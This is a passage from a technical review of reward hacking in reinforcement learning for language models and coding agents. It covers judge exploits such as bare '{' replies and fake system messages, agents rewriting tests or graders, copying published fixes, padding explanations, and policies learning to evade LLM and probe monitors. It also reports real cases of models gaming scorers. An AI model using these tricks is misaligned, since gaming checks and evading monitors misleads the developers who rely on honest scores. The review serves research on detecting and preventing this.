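Selection error is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. If every attempt were either right or wrong, it would equal one minus the AUC. The other property is the average of $\tilde r - r^*$, the verifier's score for an explanation minus its true reward. A verifier is optimistic if this average is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

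The sufficiency proxy, for example, measures only how far the cited features determine the decision. An explanation that cites two of the three relevant features has a true reward of 0.8, and one that cites all ten features has a true reward of 0.46. The proxy gives the first a lower score than the second, which gets the maximum score because all ten features together always determine the decision.

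| Verifier | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only (ignores irrelevant citations) | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only (checks the stated decision) | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
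| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated rules, with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The last column gives one figure per training run. Every run lasted 150 steps and started from the same fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.731. The exact reward measured the results on 96 requests from rule sets outside the training data.

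### Padding, stalled training and a harmless judge

After one run with the sufficiency proxy, the proxy score was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one late example, it cited eight features to explain a blocked email when only three mattered. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring only their length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour, with a proxy score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

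Outcome-only training mostly stalled. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so all the attempts in a group received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. The proxy score was perfect, while the true reward stayed close to its starting value.

By the end of training, the verifier with outdated rules scored explanations more than 0.3 below their true reward. This did no clear harm because the verifier still ranked the explanations almost correctly, and GRPO only compares attempts within a group.

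Arunkumar and colleagues used a Claude Haiku model as the LLM judge. They had informally expected the policy to exploit it, because at the start of training the judge gave an average of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731. But its selection error was low, and the trained model scored 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 average for the exact reward. This was one run, and the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, while a program calculated the reward from that list. Deciding whether an agent has completed a task leaves far more room for error.

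Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. That figure depends on weighting selection error by the share of steps that updated the model. Without the weighting, the difference disappears in these runs. The noisy verifier in the table had about the same selection error as the sufficiency and recall-only proxies, and reduced true reward by about as much. However, the developer would have seen scores below the true ones with the noisy verifier and near-perfect scores with the optimistic ones.

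### What failed to replicate

When the researchers repeated the experiment with different training software, two base models and several other changes, the damage was smaller. In the original runs, the sufficiency proxy left the model 0.218 below one trained with the exact reward. In ten new comparisons, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and was larger than two standard errors in seven. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trained parameters and the length of training did not explain the smaller gap.

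A formula fitted to the original runs also failed to predict the new ones. It predicted a loss of 0.311 for the sufficiency proxy in the first replication, but the actual loss was 0.084. It predicted 0.389 for outcome-only training, but the actual loss was 0.033. In another setup, the loss from outcome-only training was 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in the next, so a stalled run can drift as much as a hacked one.

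The general pattern held up better. Models trained with the sufficiency proxy again cited more features than those trained with the exact reward, and the outcome-only reward again saturated. The new runs also gave clearer evidence that optimism matters. Verifiers with selection errors of about 0.2 led to losses of 0.08 to 0.12 if they were optimistic, but only 0.01 to 0.02 if they were just noisy. The new runs are a better test of whether the audit works as a forecast, because the researchers computed the selection errors in the table only after the original runs had finished.

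They also tried training on 14 real access-control policies. The model could already explain most of those decisions well, so training stalled even with the exact reward and gave no usable measure of damage.

Auditing the verifier alone is not enough, because one result shows that the damage can also depend on the starting policy. When training started from a weak version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency proxy did almost no measurable damage (0.017). With the same verifier, the damage rose to 0.087 after more fine-tuning had made the starting policy better at the task. Rajan's audit of software tests has the same limitation, since it identified wrong patches that the tests accept but did not measure how often an agent would write them.

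### Measuring how often the policy uses a trick

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine both pieces of information. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge comparing its answers to reference answers. They tracked 14 kinds of trick, such as replying with only "{" or "Thought process:", or claiming without any work that the answer is correct. For each one they calculated its exposure:

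$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of responses per training step (256), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the trick, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the trick. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times the trick is rewarded per step at the start of training.

The starting model almost never used these tricks. They appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs without any intervention showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore inserted the tricks into a short round of fine-tuning, at different rates, before reinforcement learning. In some runs they inserted only two, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors would point to different tricks. The same judge graded both of these runs:

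| Run | Trick | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims authority for its answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Claims a proof without giving it | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Claims a proof without giving it | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Poses as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In run A, the policy first exploited the claim of authority, although the judge accepted the claim of a proof more often. In run B, it first exploited the claim of a proof, although it initially posed as a system message more often. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit came first in both runs, and in all six runs of this kind.

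In the main experiment, the researchers inserted all 14 tricks in 33 runs, and the policy exploited at least one trick in 12 of them. In all 12, the trick it exploited first had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that trick in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's usage rate alone predicted it in 2. This evidence is somewhat weaker than 12 independent runs would provide, because the runs came from only three starting policies.

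### Forecasts for new judges

Lyu and colleagues developed the method with four judges and then tested it on three others, training three policies against each. In the earlier runs, no policy had adopted a trick with an exposure below 1.92. Using that value as a threshold, they correctly classified eight of the nine new runs as exploited or not. The misclassified run had an exposure of 2.74 but showed no exploitation. In the five runs where the policy exploited the judge, exposure correctly identified the first trick in all five, and the acceptance rate did so in three.

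A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can also be easier to exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the original judges, had an accuracy of 93.3% on ordinary answers, and a version fine-tuned as a verifier reached 97.9%. But the fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63% of problems, up from 13%, and "Thought process:" on 61%, up from 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

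More accurate judges are not usually easier to exploit, however. The xVerify judge in the same study was 98.5% accurate and accepted almost none of the tricks, and Mahmoud and colleagues found less exploitation with their more accurate judge. A developer choosing between judges should test them on likely tricks as well as on ordinary answers.

All the exploitation in the main experiment occurred on hard problems, which the model solved about 17% of the time before fine-tuning. On easy problems, which it solved about 76% of the time, even tricks with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread. An accepted trick on a hard problem was often one of the few rewarded attempts in its group, so it received an advantage about 2.6 times as large as one on an easy problem.

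Easy tasks do not always prevent exploitation. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model received a hidden reward for using the word "silver" while following writing instructions. The word took over after 47 training steps when the instructions were trivial, 38 when they were nearly impossible, and 77 when the model could gradually improve at them. Unlike Lyu and colleagues' tricks, the word could be added to a good answer, so it still earned extra reward after the model had mastered the task.

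### What happens after a repair

Lyu and colleagues also simulated repairing a known flaw by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one trick. Beforehand, they recorded which trick they expected the policy to exploit instead. Exposure predicted the right trick in three runs, while the acceptance rate did so in none. In the fourth run, the prediction from exposure failed because the judge accepted the predicted trick only 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for the policy's ordinary answers, so the trick earned almost no advantage. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick the policy had originally exploited, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

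Exposure predicts only which trick the policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to another trick that the judge accepted more often. Once most attempts in a group use the first trick, an attempt gains an advantage only if it receives a higher reward than that trick does. Developers would therefore have to measure exposure again as the policy changes.

### Forecasting the timing from smaller runs

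*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when reward hacking will become common in coding runs. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts hack the reward. In the main test, the prompt names the function that will evaluate the code, `run_tests()`, but does not show it. The model can write its own version of the function, and gets full reward if its code passes either the real tests or the tests it wrote.

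The starting policy's hacking rate was a poor guide to the onset. Some models hacked more often at first but took longer to reach the halfway point, and changing the order of the problems or the number of attempts also moved the onset. SimHack therefore simulates the whole run:

1. The starting model attempts every problem many times, and a detector labels each attempt as correct, hacking or other. This gives the probability of each behaviour on each problem.
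2. The simulator follows the planned order of problems and draws attempts at random from these probabilities.
3. It calculates how the resulting rewards would change the model's behaviour on every problem, including problems outside the current batch.
4. It repeats this for every training step, then simulates the whole run 100 times to get a range of possible onsets.

In simplified form, one step of the simulation is

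$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ contains the probabilities at step *t* and $B_t$ is the batch of simulated attempts. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens each existing behaviour, and $\beta$ adds the effect that rewarding a behaviour on one problem has on others. SimHack learns both from real training runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it to forecast when exploitation would begin under eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter one. On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Using five real runs to predict five others of the same plan gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. SimHack also ranked the plans well by onset, with a correlation of 0.85.

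Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight plans. This would happen if hacking never became dominant there, because the researchers then record the last training step as the onset. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to select four orderings of the training problems, then trained real models with them. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems made it begin earlier, perhaps because the hard problems left for later produced few correct attempts to compete with the hack.

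The simulator needs little compute and runs on an ordinary processor, but producing its inputs takes a lot. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Measuring the starting behaviour required 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about 17 times as many as an average training run in the dataset. This much computation is worthwhile for a developer comparing many plans with the same starting model, but not for one with a single plan.

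### What each method needs and predicts

| Method | What the developer needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier audit (Arunkumar and colleagues) | Test answers with known true rewards, plus a short trial run to detect stalling | Whether training will help, stall, add noise or reward a trick |
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | A list of tricks, the judge's acceptance rates and samples from the starting policy | Which trick the policy will exploit first, and roughly when |
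| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Small training runs on the same problems, samples from the starting policy and a hack detector | When a known kind of hacking will become dominant |

Only the verifier audit directly addresses the original question of whether training will raise the true reward or just the proxy, but its evidence on the size of the effect is the weakest. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) also found that direction is easier to predict than size. It studied coding and number-puzzle runs in which a stronger verifier occasionally rechecked attempts. The sign of a quantity computed from the starting state correctly predicted, in 33 of 39 runs, whether hacking would be suppressed, but its magnitude did not predict which way of choosing attempts to recheck would work best.

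None of the three main studies tested its forecasts on agents that work over many steps. Exposure looks the easiest to adapt to such agents. A developer could sample a coding agent's attempts at the training tasks, count the patches that special-case the example in the bug report, as in the `kernS` trick, and run the tests to see what share of those patches pass. Someone would still have to recognise the patches, which is harder than spotting a lone "{".

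### Tricks the starting policy never produces

A verifier audit uses test answers written by people or programs, so it can find a flaw that the starting policy has never exploited. Arunkumar and colleagues' audit would flag the sufficiency proxy's vulnerability to padding regardless of the model. But it covers only six kinds of explanation, so it would miss a trick that nobody thought to include. It also can't show whether the policy will ever discover the flaw.

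If a trick never appears in the 4,000 responses that Lyu and colleagues sampled, they can still put an upper limit on its exposure. They can be 95% confident that the policy uses the trick less than 0.075% of the time, so its exposure is at most 0.19 even if the judge always accepts it. That is a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any trick took hold in the main experiment, which makes exploitation unlikely within 300 steps. It could still happen in a longer run, and their timing formula, if it held this far outside their data, would put the onset for an exposure of 0.19 at roughly 1,600 steps.

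Prime Intellect's experiments show that it can happen much sooner. In one of them, the company rewarded the small Llama model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. At first, the word appeared in 0.16% of stories, or about one story in every five batches of 128 (an exposure of 0.2). After 100 steps, it appeared in 47.7%. The learning rate was 100 times higher than Lyu and colleagues', so a threshold from one setup may not apply to another. The starting rate is also very uncertain. The company's reported rates all match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" had appeared in just one story at the start, and a slightly smaller sample could easily have missed it.

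SimHack can forecast the use of a trick on a problem where the model has never used it, because it learns how hacking spreads from one problem to another. If the starting model has never used the trick on any problem, the forecast relies on an assumed value, because the simulator replaces probabilities of zero with a small positive number. The predicted onset may depend on the number chosen. If the trick is also missing from the reference runs, the simulator has no data on how it spreads.

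In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of such rare tricks. It started a model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. Early in training, the estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low. Their trend did predict which exploits would become common, but the group used fine-tuning on examples of exploits instead of reinforcement learning, and it considers the prediction task too easy. The estimates were too low because starting the reasoning with a plan to cheat missed the most common way these exploits first appeared. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 62.5% came from reasoning that contained no words about cheating or bypassing the tests, so the model had apparently written that exploitative code by accident.

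## How agents exploit graders that really run

An agent can't pass a test that really runs just by wording its reply persuasively. A reply consisting only of "Thought process:" fooled several judge models, but it would fail every test of `kernS`. An agent can still exploit real execution if it can change the grader or look up the answer. Coding agents can often do one or both, because they work with a shell, a file system and sometimes an internet connection. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated auditor called BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

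An agent can get a pass on the `kernS` bug without earning it. The tests may be too weak to reject the special-case patch. The agent may alter the grader, for example by changing the tests or the program that reports their results. Or it may copy the fix that SymPy's developers published.

Special-case patches, rewritten tests and copied fixes need different remedies. Better tests catch special-case patches, but only if the agent can't rewrite the tests. Isolating the grader prevents rewriting but doesn't stop copied fixes, which pass because they are correct. A copied fix might satisfy a user who only wants the bug fixed, but it is no evidence that the agent can repair a bug. Rewarding it also trains the agent to search for existing fixes, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

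An August 2026 investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to trick a cybersecurity evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Which shortcuts went with passing

The Qwen Team's paper *The Verification Horizon* compares shortcuts by how often the attempts that used them passed. An automated reviewer labelled suspicious behaviour in a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at its training tasks. The team had already blocked some obvious shortcuts by deleting later commits from each project's history and cutting off the internet for tasks that did not need it. Overall, the model passed 60.0% of its attempts.

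| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with what the tests check | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking for a fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
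| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Retrieving the solution was the only behavior associated with a clearly higher pass rate, 12.35 points above the overall rate. The team concludes that closing the gaps had made tampering less effective. That is plausible, but an agent may also tamper because it is stuck, and its pass rate would then be low even if tampering helped. Published solutions may also be easier to find for well-known projects, where the agent might have done better anyway. Comparing attempts at the same task would separate these explanations.

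Attempts that retrieved a solution made up only about 5% of passes. But reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common, so the team added a monitor to training.

### A monitor that also defines success

The monitor searches a log of the agent's commands, network connections, version-control operations and file edits for patterns such as opening the original pull request. Training applies a penalty when the monitor finds one. Periodically, a reviewer agent reads a sample of new attempts, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring shortcuts to the list of patterns.

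The team calls a pass clean if the attempt did not trigger the monitor and hacked if it did. Adding the two gives the ordinary pass rate, shown in the last column:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
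| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor.

The improvement in clean passes is partly circular, because the monitor used to penalise the agent was also used to classify passes as clean. An agent that learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect would also show fewer hacked passes and more clean ones. The reviewer's updates reduce this risk, but the team reports no check by people or by a monitor not used in training.

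The ordinary pass rate fell, which is some evidence that the agent did not merely hide the same lookups. If it had, it would probably still have passed about 78% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The monitor therefore seems to have removed something that helped the agent pass, though the penalties may also have interfered with learning in general.

The monitor's definition may also make the unmonitored agent look worse than it was, since an agent can open a suspicious page and still solve the task by itself. On SWE-bench Verified, the unmonitored agent passed 80% of its flagged attempts and 75% of the others, so it might have solved many of the flagged tasks honestly. The difference was larger on SWE-bench Pro, at 67% against 48%. Some of the rise in clean passes may therefore have occurred because the monitored agent stopped looking up answers it did not need. Testing both agents without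 access to outside solutions would give a fairer comparison, because neither could pass by copying one.

### Shortcuts without any prompting

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available and nobody mentions cheating. The benchmark has four families of tasks: building data pipelines, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps, which the agent can do separately or as a chain in which later steps depend on earlier results.

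A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the right answer, partly on hidden data. A separate program searches the logs for six kinds of exploit: using leaked information, tampering, faking or skipping steps, exploiting how the grader reads the output, special-casing the visible checks, and disrupting the grading. Each run gets one score for correctness and another for integrity. In one task, the agent had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task never mentioned and copied them in two calls. The run counts as an exploit even though the answer was correct. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) also recommends reporting integrity alongside the score when an agent can edit the evaluation code.

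Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, was at 0.6%. R1-Zero was then trained entirely with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly with fine-tuning, but the two also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

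Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks that offered the same opportunities to cheat. Every model cheated more often on these, with the rate rising from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero, so a low rate on easy tasks is a poor guide to the rate on harder ones.

Hardening the environment cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Thaman did this by protecting the grader's files, restricting what the agent could read, checking each step and rejecting badly formed output. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could evidently do nearly all of this work without the exploits.

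The small percentages are less reliable than the large differences between models and the large effect of hardening. The paper describes ten instances of each task family per model, or about 60 scored steps, so the smallest possible rate above zero should be about 1.7%, but it lists rates as low as 0.3% for single families. The 13 overall rates also average 4.6%, while the paper reports a rate of 6.5% before hardening, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

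### Hacking that failed, receded and returned

Results on the harder tasks suggest that agents cheat more when honest work is less likely to succeed. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested a similar idea during training. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the ability to replace the function that tests their code, but never told them to use it. A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests.

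In the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests still checked the answer and the models' solutions didn't pass. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, which were too hard for them to solve often. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing, and hacking soon dominated. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. A fall in hacking early in training is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped for good.

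Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest work earned too little. When they used easier problems, Phi never went back to hacking, but Llama, which still solved fewer of them than Phi, did. They then kept the easier problems and limited how many correct solutions in each batch of 256 attempts could influence the update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This supports their suspicion better than the switch to easier problems does, because only the reward for honest work changed.

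They also tried several remedies. These are the results for Phi-4-mini, with the hacking rate measured while the model could still rewrite the tests and the solve rate measured while it could not:

| Training | Solutions that hack | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Could rewrite the tests, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| The same, with a penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, with a penalty based on the model's internal state | 24.9% | 12.0% |
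| Could not rewrite the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The penalty based on internal state starts from pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. Each attempt gets a score $z$ for how far its activations point that way compared with the rest of its group. If $z$ is above zero, its reward $r$ changes to

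$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With the researchers' setting of $\alpha = 2$, the multiplier is negative for any $z$ above zero, because $\sigma(z)$ is then more than a half. A correct, honest solution that scores slightly above its group's average therefore loses its whole reward. In the description, the activations come from the last token of the prompt, but all attempts in a group share the same prompt, so they would all have the same score and none would lose any reward. The researchers presumably used activations from the attempt itself.

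Neither penalty worked as well as taking away write access. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is usually simpler. They gave the models write access only to study how hacking develops.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

Taking away write access to the tests does not always stop an agent from cheating, because a grader usually has to run the agent's code, and that code can interfere with the tests while it runs. Houlamy and colleagues describe an earlier defence that ran the tests in a separate, clean container. The strongest attacker, which could read the grading code, still beat this defence in 63% of its attempts on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark.

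Their own system, SplitBench, therefore separates running the code from judging it. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. SplitBench copies the agent's changes into a fresh environment, sends in the expression and gets back a value. A trusted program outside that environment holds the expected answer and compares the value with it. Code that takes over the test environment can return any value, but falsely reporting success doesn't help, because the trusted program checks only the value. The converted tasks make an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work.

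Claude Opus 5.5 agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 to this format, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other 22 either needed something that a set of files can't capture, such as a running service, or set a target for speed. SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts.

The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weak evidence of its security because the researchers admitted a converted task only after it had rejected its prepared attacks. In more informative later tests, agents tried to cheat after reading all the grading code, but without seeing the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests carried over from the original benchmarks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench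 itself.

Separation also can't stop an agent from remembering a published solution or finding it on a site the task allows. A list of permitted sites controls where the agent can connect but not what it does there.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Developers can't close a loophole they don't know about, so they may also use a monitor during training. When it flags an attempt, they can subtract a penalty from the reward or leave the attempt out of the update. *Steering RL Training*, a post from December 2025, compares these two remedies on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could replace the tests used to grade it. Without any remedy, the trained model exploited this loophole on 79% of test problems.

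With a perfect monitor, penalizing flagged attempts and discarding them both nearly eliminated hacking, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, penalties suppressed hacking better, and it broke out in only one of the runs that used them, compared with four of those that discarded attempts. But penalties did more harm to coding ability, because they also punished innocent attempts. At the same monitor strength, models trained by discarding attempts solved 2.3 percentage points more problems.

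Each method also failed differently. In one run, the monitor discarded more than half of the attempts, so the few hacks it missed dominated those that remained. In another, the penalty was too small to offset the reward from hacks that went undetected.

The post had only three runs per setup. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten and got worse results from realistic monitors. These were LLM judges and probes, which are small classifiers run on the model's internal activations. With a standard penalty from either, most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with the same or lower accuracy did as well or better when their errors were random and therefore not exploitable.

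Models trained against a Qwen judge added more explanation around their hacks, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs examined. Three other judges not used in the training also lost 30–34% of their accuracy on these attempts. A second judge is therefore not a fully independent check, which also matters for verifying results like the Qwen Team's. All the judges had performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

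Some arithmetic shows how accurate a monitor needs to be. In this setup, a passing solution earns 3.5 and an incorrect one that runs earns 0.5. The penalty is 3. Let *a* be the monitor's accuracy on both hacks and honest attempts, and *s* the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. Hacking then pays 3.5 − 3*a* on average, and honest work pays 0.5 + 3*s* − 3(1 − *a*). The two are equal when

$$a = 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

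If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time for honest work to earn more reward than hacking. If they succeed 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 70%. Easier problems should therefore make hacking less attractive, as Wu and Tang's experiments suggest. When Wong and colleagues used no monitor, all runs on their hardest problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest.

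A larger penalty lowers the accuracy the monitor needs but strengthens the model's incentive to evade it. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. In the most heavily penalised setup, 40% of runs broke down, with the model returning only wrong answers. Discarding flagged attempts kept the model from changing its activations to evade a probe, but the model could still find hacks the probe had never recognised. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

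### Telling hacking from honest failure

A monitor that penalises honest mistakes makes honest work less rewarding, so it has to distinguish those mistakes from hacking. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, designed a task in which both can produce the same score. An agent matches customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders in its report that it marked complete.

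Suppose two agents are each given six orders. One processes all six but gets three wrong. The other processes three correctly and removes the other three from the report. Both get a visible score of 100%, although only half of each agent's work is right. Kezendirane identifies the manipulation by restoring the removed orders and recalculating the score. The second agent's score falls to 50%, while the first agent's stays at 100% because it removed no orders.

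Kezendirane then gave several monitors the records of real attempts by a small Llama model:

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, one set of instructions | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, another set | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

When changes to the instructions made the Llama monitor miss fewer exploits, it also raised more false alarms. Gemini did better, though 14 exploits are too few for a precise comparison. The fixed rules did best, but they were written specifically for these two kinds of exploit.

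*BenchShield* (2026) uses records from the evaluation's infrastructure to determine whether an agent used a shortcut or only had access to it. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript.

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, in which the agent raised its score by completing extra orders nobody had asked for. The rules caught none of 25 scripted examples. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but never labeled them manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The Llama monitor flagged all 25, but its explanations cited things the agent had not done.

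## Which kind of feedback improves agents most

*SWE-RM* makes the most direct comparison so far, training one coding agent with four different rewards. Combining test results with a reward model's score worked best, three percentage points ahead of test results alone. A poorly trained reward model did far worse than tests. The three-point lead is uncertain because the paper reports no repeated training runs. The evidence for most other kinds of feedback is thinner because few experiments change only the feedback.

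### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To learn whether tests or a reward model improve an agent more, researchers would have to train two agents from the same starting model, on the same tasks, with the same tools and step limits. Both agents would also need the same training budget, measured in either updates or total compute. Measuring by total compute favors a reward that takes less compute to calculate, because more is left for updates. The final evaluation has to be independent of both rewards. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* was not independent, because it shaped one agent's reward and then determined which of that agent's passes counted as clean.

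Leaderboards compare agents that differ in nearly all of these respects. In February 2026, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps by writing Python. It completed 86.9% of the standard tasks in a single run, nearly 12 points ahead of ESAT, the next-best trained model listed in the paper. That gap cannot be credited to real execution alone. ESAT learned from simulated tool replies while the leader trained in the real environment, but ESAT also learned by imitating a teacher's attempts instead of by reinforcement learning, and the paper warns that the entries differ in their underlying models, tools and sampling. Test settings also affect the scores. The leading model averaged 79.5% over four runs under its training limits and 83.2% with about twice as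 many turns and twice as much context.

### Four rewards for one coding agent

*SWE-RM* fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on agent attempts, then started every run from that model. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, excluding those that were too easy or too hard. Training used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way.

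One agent received only the result of the fail-to-pass tests, and a second received only SWE-RM's score *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. A third received a score from a weaker reward model. The fourth received a combined reward:

$$r = s + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A passing attempt earns at least 1 and a failed one at most 1, so the reward model can't rank a failure above a pass. It can only separate attempts with the same test result. This matters most when a whole group passes or fails, as two made-up groups of four attempts at the `kernS` bug show:

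| Group | Reward model's scores | Advantages with tests only | Advantages with the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, three failures | 0.8 (the pass), 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.69, −0.22, −0.66, −0.81 |
| Four failures | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.68, −0.15, −0.76, −0.76 |

Adding the reward model makes little difference in the first group. In the second, tests alone give the agent no training signal, while the combined reward reinforces the best-scored failure almost as strongly as the passing patch in the first group. That helps if the failed patch was nearly right or the tests were unfair. But an agent facing hard tasks could still get reward for failed patches that the reward model scores highly, so adding tests doesn't remove the risk that the agent will exploit the reward model.

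The risk of reward hacking may be manageable. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Agrawal and colleagues that used a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, on school-level maths. When this model supplied the whole reward, a small policy's accuracy fell from 71% to 31%. Using it only when every attempt in a group had failed avoided the hacking.

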